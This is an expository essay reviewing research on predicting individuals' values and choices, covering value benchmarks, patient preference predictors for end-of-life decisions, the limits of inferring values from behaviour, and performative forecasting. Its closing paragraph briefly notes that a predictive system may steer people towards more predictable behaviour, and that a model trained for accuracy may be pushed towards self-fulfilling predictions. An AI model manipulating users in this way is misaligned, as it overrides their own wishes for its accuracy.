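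In Wang and colleagues' study, however, written profiles beat separate statements by about 5 points. Demographics may explain part of the difference, but the profiles still led by almost 3 points without them. The two results are compatible because processing can't add information but can make it easier to use, and how much this helps depends on the model. Sorensen and colleagues trained their predictor to work with raw examples. Wang and colleagues used a model without this training, and applying conclusions already drawn may have been easier for it than drawing them from dozens of statements.

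Another advantage of profiles for a personal agent is that the user can read and correct them. The predictions also fit the text of the profiles. When shown two profiles and two sets of predictions, Gemini matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset.

### Twenty-five calibration answers

Epstein and colleagues tested how much a few answers help a model predict which values a person will see in a social media post. Each of their 1,079 participants rated how strongly 30 posts expressed each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values, then answered 25 calibration questions about other posts. The researchers chose the questions that people had disagreed on most in an earlier study.

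| Compared with one person's ratings of a post | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without training | 0.165 |
| Another person's ratings | 0.201 |
| Average rating of the other participants | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts most people agreed about | 0.294 |
| The same, adjusted with 25 calibration answers | 0.334 |

Training GPT-4o on how people in general read posts raised the correlation by 0.129, and adjusting it to the individual added another 0.040. The second figure may overstate the gain for a new user, because the researchers tested the model on new posts but not on new people. Few people give the same 25 answers, so the model could have used the answers to identify a participant and apply what it had learned from that person's ratings of other posts. The adjustment step also combined GPT-4o's predictions for all 19 values, which might have improved the predictions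 without any personal information.

The ratings show how people interpret posts, which is somewhat related to what they value. For 8 of the 19 values, how strongly a participant held the value helped predict whether they would see it in a post.

A much smaller study suggests that the first few examples help most. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) asked five people to label the sentiment, emotions, arguments, topic and values in 50 short texts about energy policy. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model predicted the value labels with an average F1 score of 0.22 when it had no information about the person. The score rose to 0.32 with five examples of that person's other labels and 0.35 with ten, then fell to 0.33 with fifteen. The study used only five people and one small model, so it is weak evidence of exactly where the gains stop.

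### The value or the surface feature

A model can predict a person's choices well and still be wrong about the reason for them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, all of whom happen to have been family doctors. An assistant that has learned the patient's value will look for any doctor who explains things well, while one that has learned the surface pattern will recommend only family doctors.

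The researchers built such coincidences into the benchmark. A model is first given 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always prefers, for example, a formal AI agent concerned for everyone's welfare to an informal one concerned with justice. It then has to predict the user's choice between an informal agent concerned for everyone's welfare and a formal one concerned with justice, so the user must give up either the preferred value or the preferred style.

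Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, released in 2024 and 2025, predicted on average only 30% of the time that the user would stick with the value, and none reached 50%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones in most comparisons. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average from 30% to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Newer models might do better.

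The number of examples made almost no difference, with scores of 31%, 30% and 30%. We should expect this because every example fits both explanations equally well. Suppose a model initially assigns equal probability to the value and the style as the explanation for the user's choices, and assumes that people follow their real preference 90% of the time. After 40 choices in which value and style go together, the two explanations are still equally likely. If the user then gives up the preferred style once to keep the value, the probability of the value explanation rises to 90%.

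For the same reason, 30% doesn't mean the models were wrong 70% of the time. The examples don't show which explanation is true, and some people do care more about an agent's manner than its principles. The result shows which way the models lean when the evidence is even, and that an explicit instruction barely changes this. Ashkinaze and colleagues also told people which value a user preferred and had them predict the user's choices. These people picked the option with that value 91% of the time, but the models had to work out the preferred value themselves. Language models also did well when they were told it.

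An agent that tends to predict from surface features could look reliable for months. If its user has always taken trains that were both greener and cheaper than flying, the agent will predict her choices correctly whether it has learned that she cares about the climate or about money. The first time the train costs more than flying, those two explanations will lead to different predictions.

### Do values vary along only a few dimensions?

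If people's values differ along only a few dimensions, a model might need few answers from a person to place them on each one. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that human motivation passes through a small number of simple channels in the brain, because evolution could then alter behaviour with small genetic changes. The essay suggests there may be about ten dimensions.

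To show why this matters, it uses a formula by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng for learning from an expert's behaviour:

m ≥ 2k ÷ (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k ÷ δ)

Here m is the number of demonstrations, k is the number of dimensions, ε is the acceptable error, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and γ sets how far ahead the expert plans. With ε at 0.1, δ at 0.05 and γ at 0.99, 1,000 dimensions require about 21 billion demonstrations and ten require about 120 million.

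The formula gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough, but far fewer may also be enough. People, for example, form a fair idea of a friend's tastes after seeing far fewer than 120 million decisions. The essay instead treats 21 billion as a minimum and concludes that complex values would be nearly impossible to learn.

The essay also proposes a test in which researchers ask people to compare pairs of options, then measure how well a model predicts each person's new comparisons as it sees more of their earlier ones. With ten dimensions, accuracy should level off at about 150 comparisons.

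A simple statistical model shows what the test might find. Suppose all dimensions matter equally, the questions are random mixtures of them, the predictor knows from other people's answers what each question measures, and noise makes up half of the variation in answers. If r is the number of answers divided by the number of dimensions, the share of the predictable variation that a model can capture is roughly

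1 − (√(r² + 4) − r) ÷ 2

| Answers seen | 10 dimensions | 100 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 81% | 22% | 2.5% |
| 150 | 93% | 50% | 7% |
| 500 | 98% | 81% | 22% |

With ten dimensions, the model has little left to learn after 150 answers, as the essay predicts, while with 1,000 it still has most of the learning to do. The test should distinguish these two cases. But real dimensions are unlikely to matter equally, and if a few matter a lot and hundreds matter a little, the gains from more answers will shrink gradually, with no clear bend in the curve.

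Predictions can stop improving for reasons other than values having few dimensions. The model may be too weak to use more answers, or the new answers may repeat what the old ones revealed. In Park and colleagues' study, using five times as much of each interview raised accuracy by only about 2 points, but adding survey answers to the full interview raised it by another 3. So there was more to learn about these people than more of the same interview would have revealed.

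Nobody seems to have run the proposed test, and the related evidence is mixed. Sorensen and colleagues sorted people into groups and gave each group a single profile. For political opinions and offensive conversations, two group profiles kept more than half of the usable information in the raw examples, and eight did about as well as a separate profile for each person. For hateful comments and moral judgments, group profiles kept much less. The moral judgments came from thousands of different values, so they would be hard to group in any case.

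Epstein and colleagues found that 25 dimensions explained 86% of the disagreement in their earlier study. That study had only 51 people, so 50 dimensions would have explained all of it. Even if the disagreements had been pure noise, the top 25 would have explained roughly 60%.

Differences between countries are simpler. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), two dimensions explain about 71% of the variation in values between societies. One runs from traditional and religious to secular, and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. But a country's average shows little about how its citizens differ from one another.

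One commenter on the essay cited evidence that a single direction in a language model's internal activity can shift its behaviour from good to bad across many subjects. Another objected that such a direction works only because the model already has a detailed understanding of goodness. A model probably also has a direction for "elephant", but sending an alien one number wouldn't explain what an elephant is.

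The objection matters less than it seems for predicting individuals, because a model can learn the complicated things people have in common from everyone else and then only has to learn how one person differs. But by the same reasoning, the evolutionary argument is weak evidence about individuals. It concerns how the brain produces motives in all humans, and simple motives could still lead to thousands of separate opinions after people have lived different lives.

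Stable exceptions, like the opposition to one wind farm, make it hard to predict a person's judgments from a few dimensions. An agent could learn how much someone generally cares about the environment from a handful of answers, but it might have to ask about each subject separately to find the exceptions.

### Noisy ratings and personalized reward models

Noise also limits how much further answers can improve predictions. Recommender systems learn from people's ratings, but people often rate the same item differently when they see it again. In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, the best recommender had a root-mean-square error of 0.86, and even perfect predictions would have had an error of 0.67 because of this noise. Noise caused about 61% of the recommender's squared error (0.67²/0.86²), so more ratings or a better model could remove only the other 39%. Anyone running the essay's test would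 therefore have to ask some questions twice to find out whether this limit was why predictions had stopped improving.

Developers of AI assistants face a similar problem when they build personalized reward models, which score responses as a particular user would. Training a separate model for each user would take too many ratings. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, which the LessWrong essay quotes, instead splits people's preferences into 2,048 independent directions. The system can then adapt to a new user by changing the weight of each direction, without further training. Most of the directions that predicted preferences well were among the first 40, which supports the idea that a few dimensions can predict much of what people prefer.

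It is less clear how well such a system can learn one person's taste from a few choices. Sorensen and colleagues included a dataset of about 1,400 people choosing between chatbot responses, but it averaged fewer than six choices per person, and the results were too noisy for firm conclusions. When they grouped these people by profile, the groups differed on things like whether they preferred simple or detailed answers. A reward model could predict many of a user's choices from that preference alone, without learning anything about the user's values.

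## Predicting what patients would want

When an adult is unconscious or has severe dementia, someone else must accept or refuse treatment for them. Most people leave no written instructions (advance directives), and those that exist often don't cover the situation that arises.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped, starving her brain of oxygen. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state, kept alive by artificial feeding. She had left no advance directive, and her husband and parents disagreed about what she would have wanted.

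In many countries, a surrogate, the person who decides for a patient who cannot, is supposed to use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would choose in her present circumstances, if she were able to decide, from the moral claim that doctors should do what she would have chosen. If nobody can tell what she would have chosen, the usual fallback is to do what is best for her. The two standards can conflict. For example, a blood transfusion might save a woman who had always refused transfusions on religious grounds, but substituted judgment would rule it out.

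### How well relatives predict

Researchers can't ask unconscious patients whether their surrogates were right, so they study people who can still answer. They describe an illness and ask the patient whether she would want a certain treatment, and her surrogate separately predicts her answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months she is unlikely to wake. The patient says whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped, and the surrogate predicts what she will say.

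*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted what patients wanted 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't improve accuracy.

Other evidence on conversations is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1997 study in which surrogates predicted better after listening to the patient discuss her values with a researcher. But *I Wish I Knew* cites research on couples in which people who had planned for their own care were no better at reporting their partner's wishes than those who had not.

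Earp and colleagues write that surrogates' accuracy "seems to hover around chance", and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes a similar claim. This is too harsh if chance means a coin flip, which would be right 50% of the time on a yes-or-no question. But surrogates can do worse than a simple rule. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* tested 200 pairs on four choices, each between a clot-dissolving drug and an alternative.

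| Alternative to the drug | Patients' most common choice | Patients who made it | Surrogates who were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | Drug | 97.5% | 96% |
| Procedure to remove the clot | Drug | 90.5% | 87% |
| Standard randomized trial | Drug | 78.5% | 74% |
| Adaptive randomized trial | Trial | 58% | 49% |

The surrogates were right 76.5% of the time overall. Predicting the most common choice for everyone would have been right 81% of the time and would have beaten them in all four scenarios. The researchers also calculated kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

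Kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the top row, 97.5% of patients chose the drug and 97.5% of surrogates predicted it. Pairing patients with surrogates at random would therefore produce about 95.1% agreement. Actual agreement was 96%, so kappa was only 0.18. In the bottom row it was −0.02. But few people have discussed clinical trials with their families, so these scenarios may have been unusually hard for surrogates.

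### The most common wish as a predictor

Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000), in *Modal Preferences Predict Elderly Patients' Life-sustaining Treatment Choices*, compared surrogates with a rule that predicted the most common preference. They asked 401 outpatients aged 65 or over about four life-sustaining treatments in nine imagined illnesses. The patients had chosen their own surrogates, who were no more accurate overall than the rule. Many comparisons of formulas with experts have likewise found no overall advantage from extra knowledge of the person.

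Houts, Smucker and colleagues (2002), in *Predicting Elderly Outpatients' Life-Sustaining Treatment Preferences over Time*, asked healthy older outpatients and their surrogates such questions three times over two years. This time the rule was more accurate than the surrogates, even when the rule used two-year-old data and the surrogates made new predictions. But the rule covered only the 27 combinations of treatment and illness that met a threshold for inclusion, so the comparison may have left out choices on which patients were more divided.

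A rule can predict patients' wishes even if its data come from other people. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, built one from published surveys of Americans. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse. In scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both did better than the 68% in the review, probably because these scenarios were easier. Many scenarios gave no percentages, so the researchers had to judge what phrases such as "unlikely" meant.

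### How stable patients' wishes are

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* summarizes a systematic review by Auriemma and colleagues, which found that most patients' wishes about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs.

If 30% of answers to a yes-or-no question changed purely because of noise, the best possible predictor would be right between 70% and 82% of the time, and a surrogate with 68% accuracy would be close to that limit. But if those patients had really changed their minds, a surrogate who predicted on the day the patient answered could in principle be right every time.

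Some changes in patients' preferences are predictable. In Houts and colleagues' study, every shift in the most common preference over the two years was towards refusing treatment. A rule or an advance directive that nobody updates could therefore lead doctors to give people treatment they no longer want.

Serious illness may change people's wishes in less predictable ways. Someone who has always dreaded paralysis may find life worth living once she is paralysed. Earp and colleagues aim to predict the preferences a patient held when she was last able to decide, so even a perfect version of their system could miss how she would have adapted.

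### From a population rule to a personal model

Shalowitz and colleagues proposed making their rule more specific. A doctor would enter the patient's condition and characteristics into a computer, which would report how many similar people want the treatment. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal called the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, a large survey would ask people about their background, health, values, relevant experiences and treatment wishes in hypothetical scenarios. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which wishes, then estimate the probability that a new patient would want a treatment.

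The estimate could inform the surrogate, who would still make the decision, or, more radically, it could replace the surrogate. People could also state in an advance directive whether they want a relative or the predictor to decide.

Earp and colleagues' personalized version would start with a language model and fine-tune it, meaning train it further, on material about one patient. This could include:

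- her emails, blog posts and social media activity;
- health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors;
- her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments;
- her choices in exercises that make her trade one thing against another, such as a longer life against less pain;
- what relatives say about her wishes after she loses the ability to decide.

Developers could repeat the medical material more often during training so that it counts for more than, say, a shopping history. They could also start the model from population surveys to combine the personal and statistical approaches. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strong and certain that preference was, and how much she would want her family involved. Surrogates and doctors would consult these predictions alongside other evidence. Ideally, the patient would have agreed in advance to the use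 of her data.

*Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that no hospital had adopted a predictor 18 years after the original proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they are still working on a prototype and have not formally tested it.

### Tests with survey data and language models

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), the largest recent test, used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. It compared a model trained on demographics, one trained on data that health records are likely to contain, and one trained on richer information about individual preferences. All three predicted whether participants would want resuscitation more accurately than the participants' partners did. The best model's accuracy was 70.6%.

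The best model was about 11 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer if 60% of participants wanted resuscitation, but less than three points more accurate if 68% did. Outperforming partners is weaker evidence of skill, since always guessing the most common answer has also outperformed them.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that used the language model GPT-4o with 15 people aged 40 or over in Singapore. Participants told the system what they valued in daily life, their goals for medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. For each of five scenarios, they said whether they would want resuscitation and then saw the system's recommendation. Their feedback on each recommendation went into the instructions for the next one.

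Participants agreed with 65 of the system's 75 recommendations (86.7%), but in nine of those cases they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the system's reasons. The system therefore matched their original choices in only 56 cases (75%). Predicting the majority's choice in each scenario would have matched 53. That baseline has the advantage of using the participants' own answers, but a lead of three cases in such a small group is still little evidence of predictive skill.

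Nine of the 15 participants also changed at least one stated preference during the session. One lowered her tolerance for both pain and cost from 5 to 1 after reading about a long stay in a nursing home. An agent with only her initial settings would have been wrong about what she wanted an hour later.

Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues' *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from real cancer patients' answers. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices between cancer treatments that differed in survival, side effects on daily life and cost, GPT-4 predicted 20 more with about 70% accuracy. In a test that varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten and then levelled off. Synthetic patients may follow simpler rules than real ones, so these results may overstate how well GPT-4 would predict real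 patients' choices.

None of these studies fine-tuned a language model on a real patient's writing, so they don't test Earp and colleagues' main proposal. The studies also used hypothetical choices. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on people who are close to losing the ability to decide, and asking them again if they recover. But a patient's answer after recovery may differ from the one she would have given before she fell ill.

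### Predictions and reasons

Suppose a model predicts that the woman in the vegetative state would refuse artificial feeding because most women of her age and background would. Some philosophers object that even if the prediction is correct, relying on it doesn't respect her as someone who made her own decisions, because her age would not be her reason for refusing. On the strictest version of this view, a surrogate should use only the reasons and evidence that the patient would have considered.

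Earp and colleagues answer that knowing whether a patient wants treatment helps even if nobody knows why. This seems right if the aim is to carry out the patient's wishes, since a statistic can be evidence of what they want without being their reason for wanting it. But this answer won't satisfy someone who thinks that respecting patients also means reaching the decision the way they would have.

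The personalized version is partly a response to this objection. Earp and colleagues imagine it citing an old email in which a patient wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who worked on the Swiss predictor, doubt that a language model could understand a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that the family could judge the cited evidence for themselves. The model's explanation might not reflect how it reached its prediction, but the email would still be useful if the family could check that it was real.

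That example is also open to the criticism in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, which argues that personalized predictors face a dilemma. A family that has such a clear email hardly needs a prediction, and a model with nothing relevant to learn from can't make a good one. The predictor would be most useful between these extremes, if it could combine many weak clues that a family would miss. That would have to be tested, but the evidence from other settings is discouraging. Facebook posts didn't reliably help language models judge people's personalities, and in the Dutch contest thousands of survey answers couldn't replace a direct question about having children. So a patient's answers to questions about treatment are probably a better source than her emails.

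### Patients with unusual values

A predictor can be accurate on average and still be consistently wrong about the same group of people. Suppose 75 of 100 patients would refuse treatment in a permanent coma and 25 would want it. A rule that always predicts refusal is right 75% of the time, but it is wrong about all 25 patients who want to be kept alive. Surrogates who are right 68% of the time in both groups make 32 errors, but they are right about 17 of those 25. Someone who wants treatment would have good reason to prefer the surrogates, especially because death can't be reversed.

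Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their rule misses these patients but expect better data to help identify them. A personalized model might identify them from their own statements, but Starke and Jox warn that it could default to the views most common in its original training data. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) raises a related question: "Whose moral universe does the model inhabit?"

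Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that developers can address by changing how strongly fine-tuning affects the model. They may be right, but simulated people have tended to be too typical, and in the Dutch panel simulations did worst for people with unusual patterns of answers. A convincing test would measure accuracy separately for patients who disagree with the majority. Giving the surrogate a probability rather than a verdict would also help, since a 25% chance that the patient wants to live is a reason to look for more evidence.

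### Who patients want to decide

Some patients may care more about who decides than about whether the decision matches their wishes. *Do patients want their families or their doctors to make treatment decisions* reports a survey in which 66% of the 822 people who hadn't named a surrogate wanted their family to decide, and 34% wanted their doctors to. But the most common reason for preferring family or a surrogate was that loved ones knew what the patient wanted. People who give that reason might change their minds if they learned how often surrogates are wrong.

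In *Patients' priorities for treatment decision making*, Rid, Wesley and colleagues (2014) found that patients had three main goals: to be treated according to their own preferences, to limit the burden on their family, and to involve their family in the decision. No goal came first for a clear majority. A model that predicts patients' preferences could serve the first two goals, but it would work against the third if it replaced the family.

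Relatives seem willing to use a predictor as long as they stay in charge. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they decided according to the patient's best interests. Many of the concerns were about control. Some surrogates feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care or that the predictions would be biased against minority groups.

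Earp and colleagues suggest that their model could also predict how much the patient would want her family involved. But this would use a prediction to decide how much predictions should count, which is unlikely to reassure someone who objects to them. Shalowitz and colleagues proposed asking people while they can still answer, which would be simpler.

Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest using a personalized predictor at that stage too, to draft an advance directive that the person can correct. This would catch many errors before they did harm, but the draft could also influence the wishes it was meant to record. In Sim and colleagues' study, the system contradicted participants' original choices 19 times, and in nine of those cases the participants decided the system was right.

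## Why choices alone do not reveal values

Even a model that could predict every choice a person would make in every possible situation wouldn't show which of those choices were mistakes. Its predictions would be all an agent needed to buy what the person would have bought, but people also want help avoiding their own mistakes.

### Three accounts of the same behaviour

Take a woman who always chooses cake when a waiter offers her cake or fruit.

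| Account of her | What she values | How she decides | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Cake | Picks what she values most | Ordering cake |
| Health-lover with a weak will | Health | Gives in to whatever tempts her | Keeping cake out of sight |
| Perverse cake-hater | Anything but cake | Picks what she values least | Ordering fruit for her |

All three accounts predict cake every time, but they call for different help. The last one is absurd, yet nothing she does contradicts it.

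In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat a person's behaviour as the joint product of her values and her "planner", which is everything that turns values into actions, including biases and lapses. They prove that even if an observer knows what she would do in every situation, any set of values fits her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. The proof is very short, because a planner can produce the behaviour directly, whatever her values are. For example, a person who eats cake might care only about stamps and eat the cake by reflex.

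Observing a person in more varied situations does not settle what she values, because each new behaviour also has more than one explanation. If she asks a friend to hide the cake, most people would conclude that she has a weak will. But the request also fits someone who loves cake and enjoys asking friends to hide things. In the extreme case, all her behaviour fits the hypothesis that she values doing exactly what she does in each situation, and so has never made a mistake.

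More ordinary versions of the problem arise whenever researchers estimate values from choices. The kidney experiments used a formula in which people choose the option they value more, apart from random noise. Adding temptation to that formula gives

Chance of choosing cake = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(V + T))

A woman regularly chooses between cake and fruit. V is how much more she values cake than fruit, and T is the pull of having cake in front of her. If V + T is the log-odds that she takes the cake, and she takes it 88% of the time, then V + T is about 2. Her choices determine only this sum. V could be 2 and T could be 0, or V could be −1 and T could be 3, in which case she values fruit more but usually gives in to temptation. In the second case, an agent that ignores temptation will wrongly conclude that she values cake more. So will an agent that allows for half of the true pull, since it will estimate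 V at 0.5.

### Why the simplest account can be wrong

When several theories fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the values and the planner.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the woman would do is a million characters long. No account of her values and planner can be much shorter, because running the planner on the values must also reproduce everything she would do. The account "she values whatever she does, and does what she values" takes those million characters and perhaps a hundred more, so it is almost as short as any account can be, but it is useless for helping her.

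A sensible account also has to specify which of her choices are errors and how large they are, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what she will pay for a keyboard. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of extra information, but this is a conjecture and the weaker half of their case. If the brain stores values separately from the process that acts on them, the shortest program for her behaviour may already contain both, and the sensible account would then need little extra information.

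Even then, preferring the simplest explanation would produce only a tie. It also can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. If every value is reversed and the planner pursues the reverse of whatever it receives, the behaviour stays the same and the program is only a few characters longer.

Even when two accounts of a person's values predict the same choices, it matters which one an agent believes, because one would lead it to buy cake and the other to hide it. By contrast, the forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that two physical theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice.

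### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others want and the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone, but they don't conclude that values are unknowable.

Some researchers build assumptions about human error into their models. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe models that allow for people's dislike of risk or their tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. They cite an experimental study in which a wrong model of human error led to large mistakes about values, and a more realistic model led to smaller ones. So imperfect assumptions can still help, although the temptation example shows that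 they can also lead a model to infer the opposite of what a person values. Because Skalse and Abate think no model of human decisions will ever be completely accurate, they calculate how wrong each common model can be before the values inferred from it become unreliable.

A simpler approach is to ask her. If she says she wishes she ate less cake, a weak will becomes much more plausible. Her statement is also behaviour, and a cake-lover could be lying, but the modest assumption that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want makes the perverse account very unlikely. However, this approach also picks up people's mistakes about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people describe their own values, and that people sometimes change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. The choice blindness experiments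 also suggest that people can be wrong about themselves.

Shared psychology helps too. Someone who has felt temptation can recognize it in others, and a language model has learned from many human descriptions of temptation and regret. It would probably reject the perverse cake-hater explanation as quickly as a person would. But it can't get a settled answer from human judgment where people disagree. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

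When a person's actions fit several explanations, evidence about how she reached her decision might show which one is right. In another of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is betting as if he holds that pair. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program, researchers could read its code to see whether it had based the decision on the cards or on Bob's confidence. Because she is human, they would first have to work out what the activity in her brain means.

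### Which ambiguities matter

Some ambiguities are harmless. For instance, doubling all of a person's values doesn't change what she or her agent should do. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied what researchers could learn about a person's values from unlimited data if they already knew how she makes decisions. This assumption removes Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but several sets of values usually still fit the data. The values are then only partially identifiable, meaning that the data rule out some possibilities but don't single one out.

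The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every set of values that fits the data recommends the same action. Skalse and colleagues found that, for most kinds of data, this holds while circumstances stay the same but can fail when they change.

Suppose a woman can travel by coach, which is worth 7 points to her, or by a train that is late one time in ten. Two accounts of her values fit her choices:

| Account of her | Train on time | Train late | Average if 10% are late | Average if 50% are late |
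|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hates delays | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Doesn't mind delays | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Under the current timetable, the train is worth 9 points on either account, so no number of trips could show which is right. If half the trains start running late, she should switch to the coach on the first account and stay with the train on the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the likely results of an action change, values inferred from earlier behaviour can assign almost any worth to that action and still fit all the earlier data.

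The cake accounts always predict the same behaviour, so an agent that picks the wrong one is wrong only about the woman's values. The train accounts eventually predict different behaviour, so an agent that doesn't know her values can also mispredict what she does. More data can then show which account is right. The agent could watch her under both timetables or ask whether she would rather have a late train or a coach.

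In theory, inconsistent choices can reveal more about a person's values than perfectly consistent ones. If someone always picks the better of two options, her choices reveal only how she ranks them. But if she makes errors that follow the formula from the kidney experiments, how often she picks an option also reveals how much more she values it. This requires a huge number of repetitions and errors that follow the formula exactly.

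*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to people whose patience changes as a reward gets closer. This is one way to model a weak will, as when the woman plans on Monday to have fruit on Friday but takes the cake when Friday comes.

### People who defy predictions

An agent that tells its user what it expects her to do faces a different problem, because the prediction may change what she does. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) imagined a person who wants above all to prove a predictor wrong, and who would turn right if told that she will turn left.

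Scriven argued that keeping a prediction secret from the person it concerns might not help. If she has the same information as the predictor and can do the same calculation, she can work out the prediction and do something else. The predictor therefore can't use that information to predict her choice correctly.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson found that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes that the predictor and the woman he is predicting can both finish their calculations. He has to work out what she will do, and she has to work out what he will predict, so each calculation depends on the other. There may be no amounts of computing power that would let both finish. If only the predictor finishes, he predicts her correctly. If he doesn't finish, he has to guess. In practice, few users could reproduce their AI agent's calculations, so they usually couldn't work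 out a private prediction in order to defy it.

Scriven's problem concerns behaviour, not values. An observer could know exactly what the contrarian wants (to prove the predictor wrong) and still be unable to tell her correctly what she will do.

### Forecasts that survive publication

Economists had worried about a broader version of this problem for decades. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Grunberg and Modigliani (*The Predictability of Social Events*) replied that a forecaster can allow for the reaction. If the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the result, at least one forecast will come true after it is published.

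For example, suppose a city forecasts that f% of festival visitors will come by train, and fear of crowding makes the actual figure (84 − 0.4f)%. A forecast of 60% then comes true, because 84 − 0.4 × 60 = 60.

Mathematicians call a forecast that equals the result a fixed point. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge has to touch the diagonal where the two are equal, so a fixed point must exist.

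Scriven objected that real reactions to a forecast can change abruptly. Suppose 55% of voters will support a candidate if the forecast puts her at 50% or below, but only 45% will if it puts her above 50%, because some of her supporters want her to do well but not to win. No single forecast of her share can be right. A yes-or-no prediction announced to a contrarian, who does the opposite of what is predicted, fails for the same reason. A probability may still be correct. If the chance that the contrarian buys something is 1 minus the announced probability, announcing 50% is correct, but no more useful than a coin flip.

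Even when a fixed point exists, it may be hard to find. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster has to know how far people will believe the forecast and how they will react. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

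Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can get around jumps by choosing forecasts partly at random. In the election example, they could announce 49.9% or 50.1% with equal probability. The result would be 55% or 45%, so forecasts and results would both average 50%. Forecasters can learn such a rule by publishing forecasts and observing what happens, so they don't need to know the reaction in advance.

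Forecasts that match results on average can still be useless. Suppose a user's chance of buying something always equals the probability her agent announces. If the agent announced 50% every time, it would be correct on average but wouldn't show which things she will buy. If it announced 100% every time, it would always be right, but only because the announcement makes her buy.

### Agents that change what people want

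Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a system can predict people accurately. It can learn what they will do, or it can steer them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) warns that even a model trained only for accuracy may have an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions.

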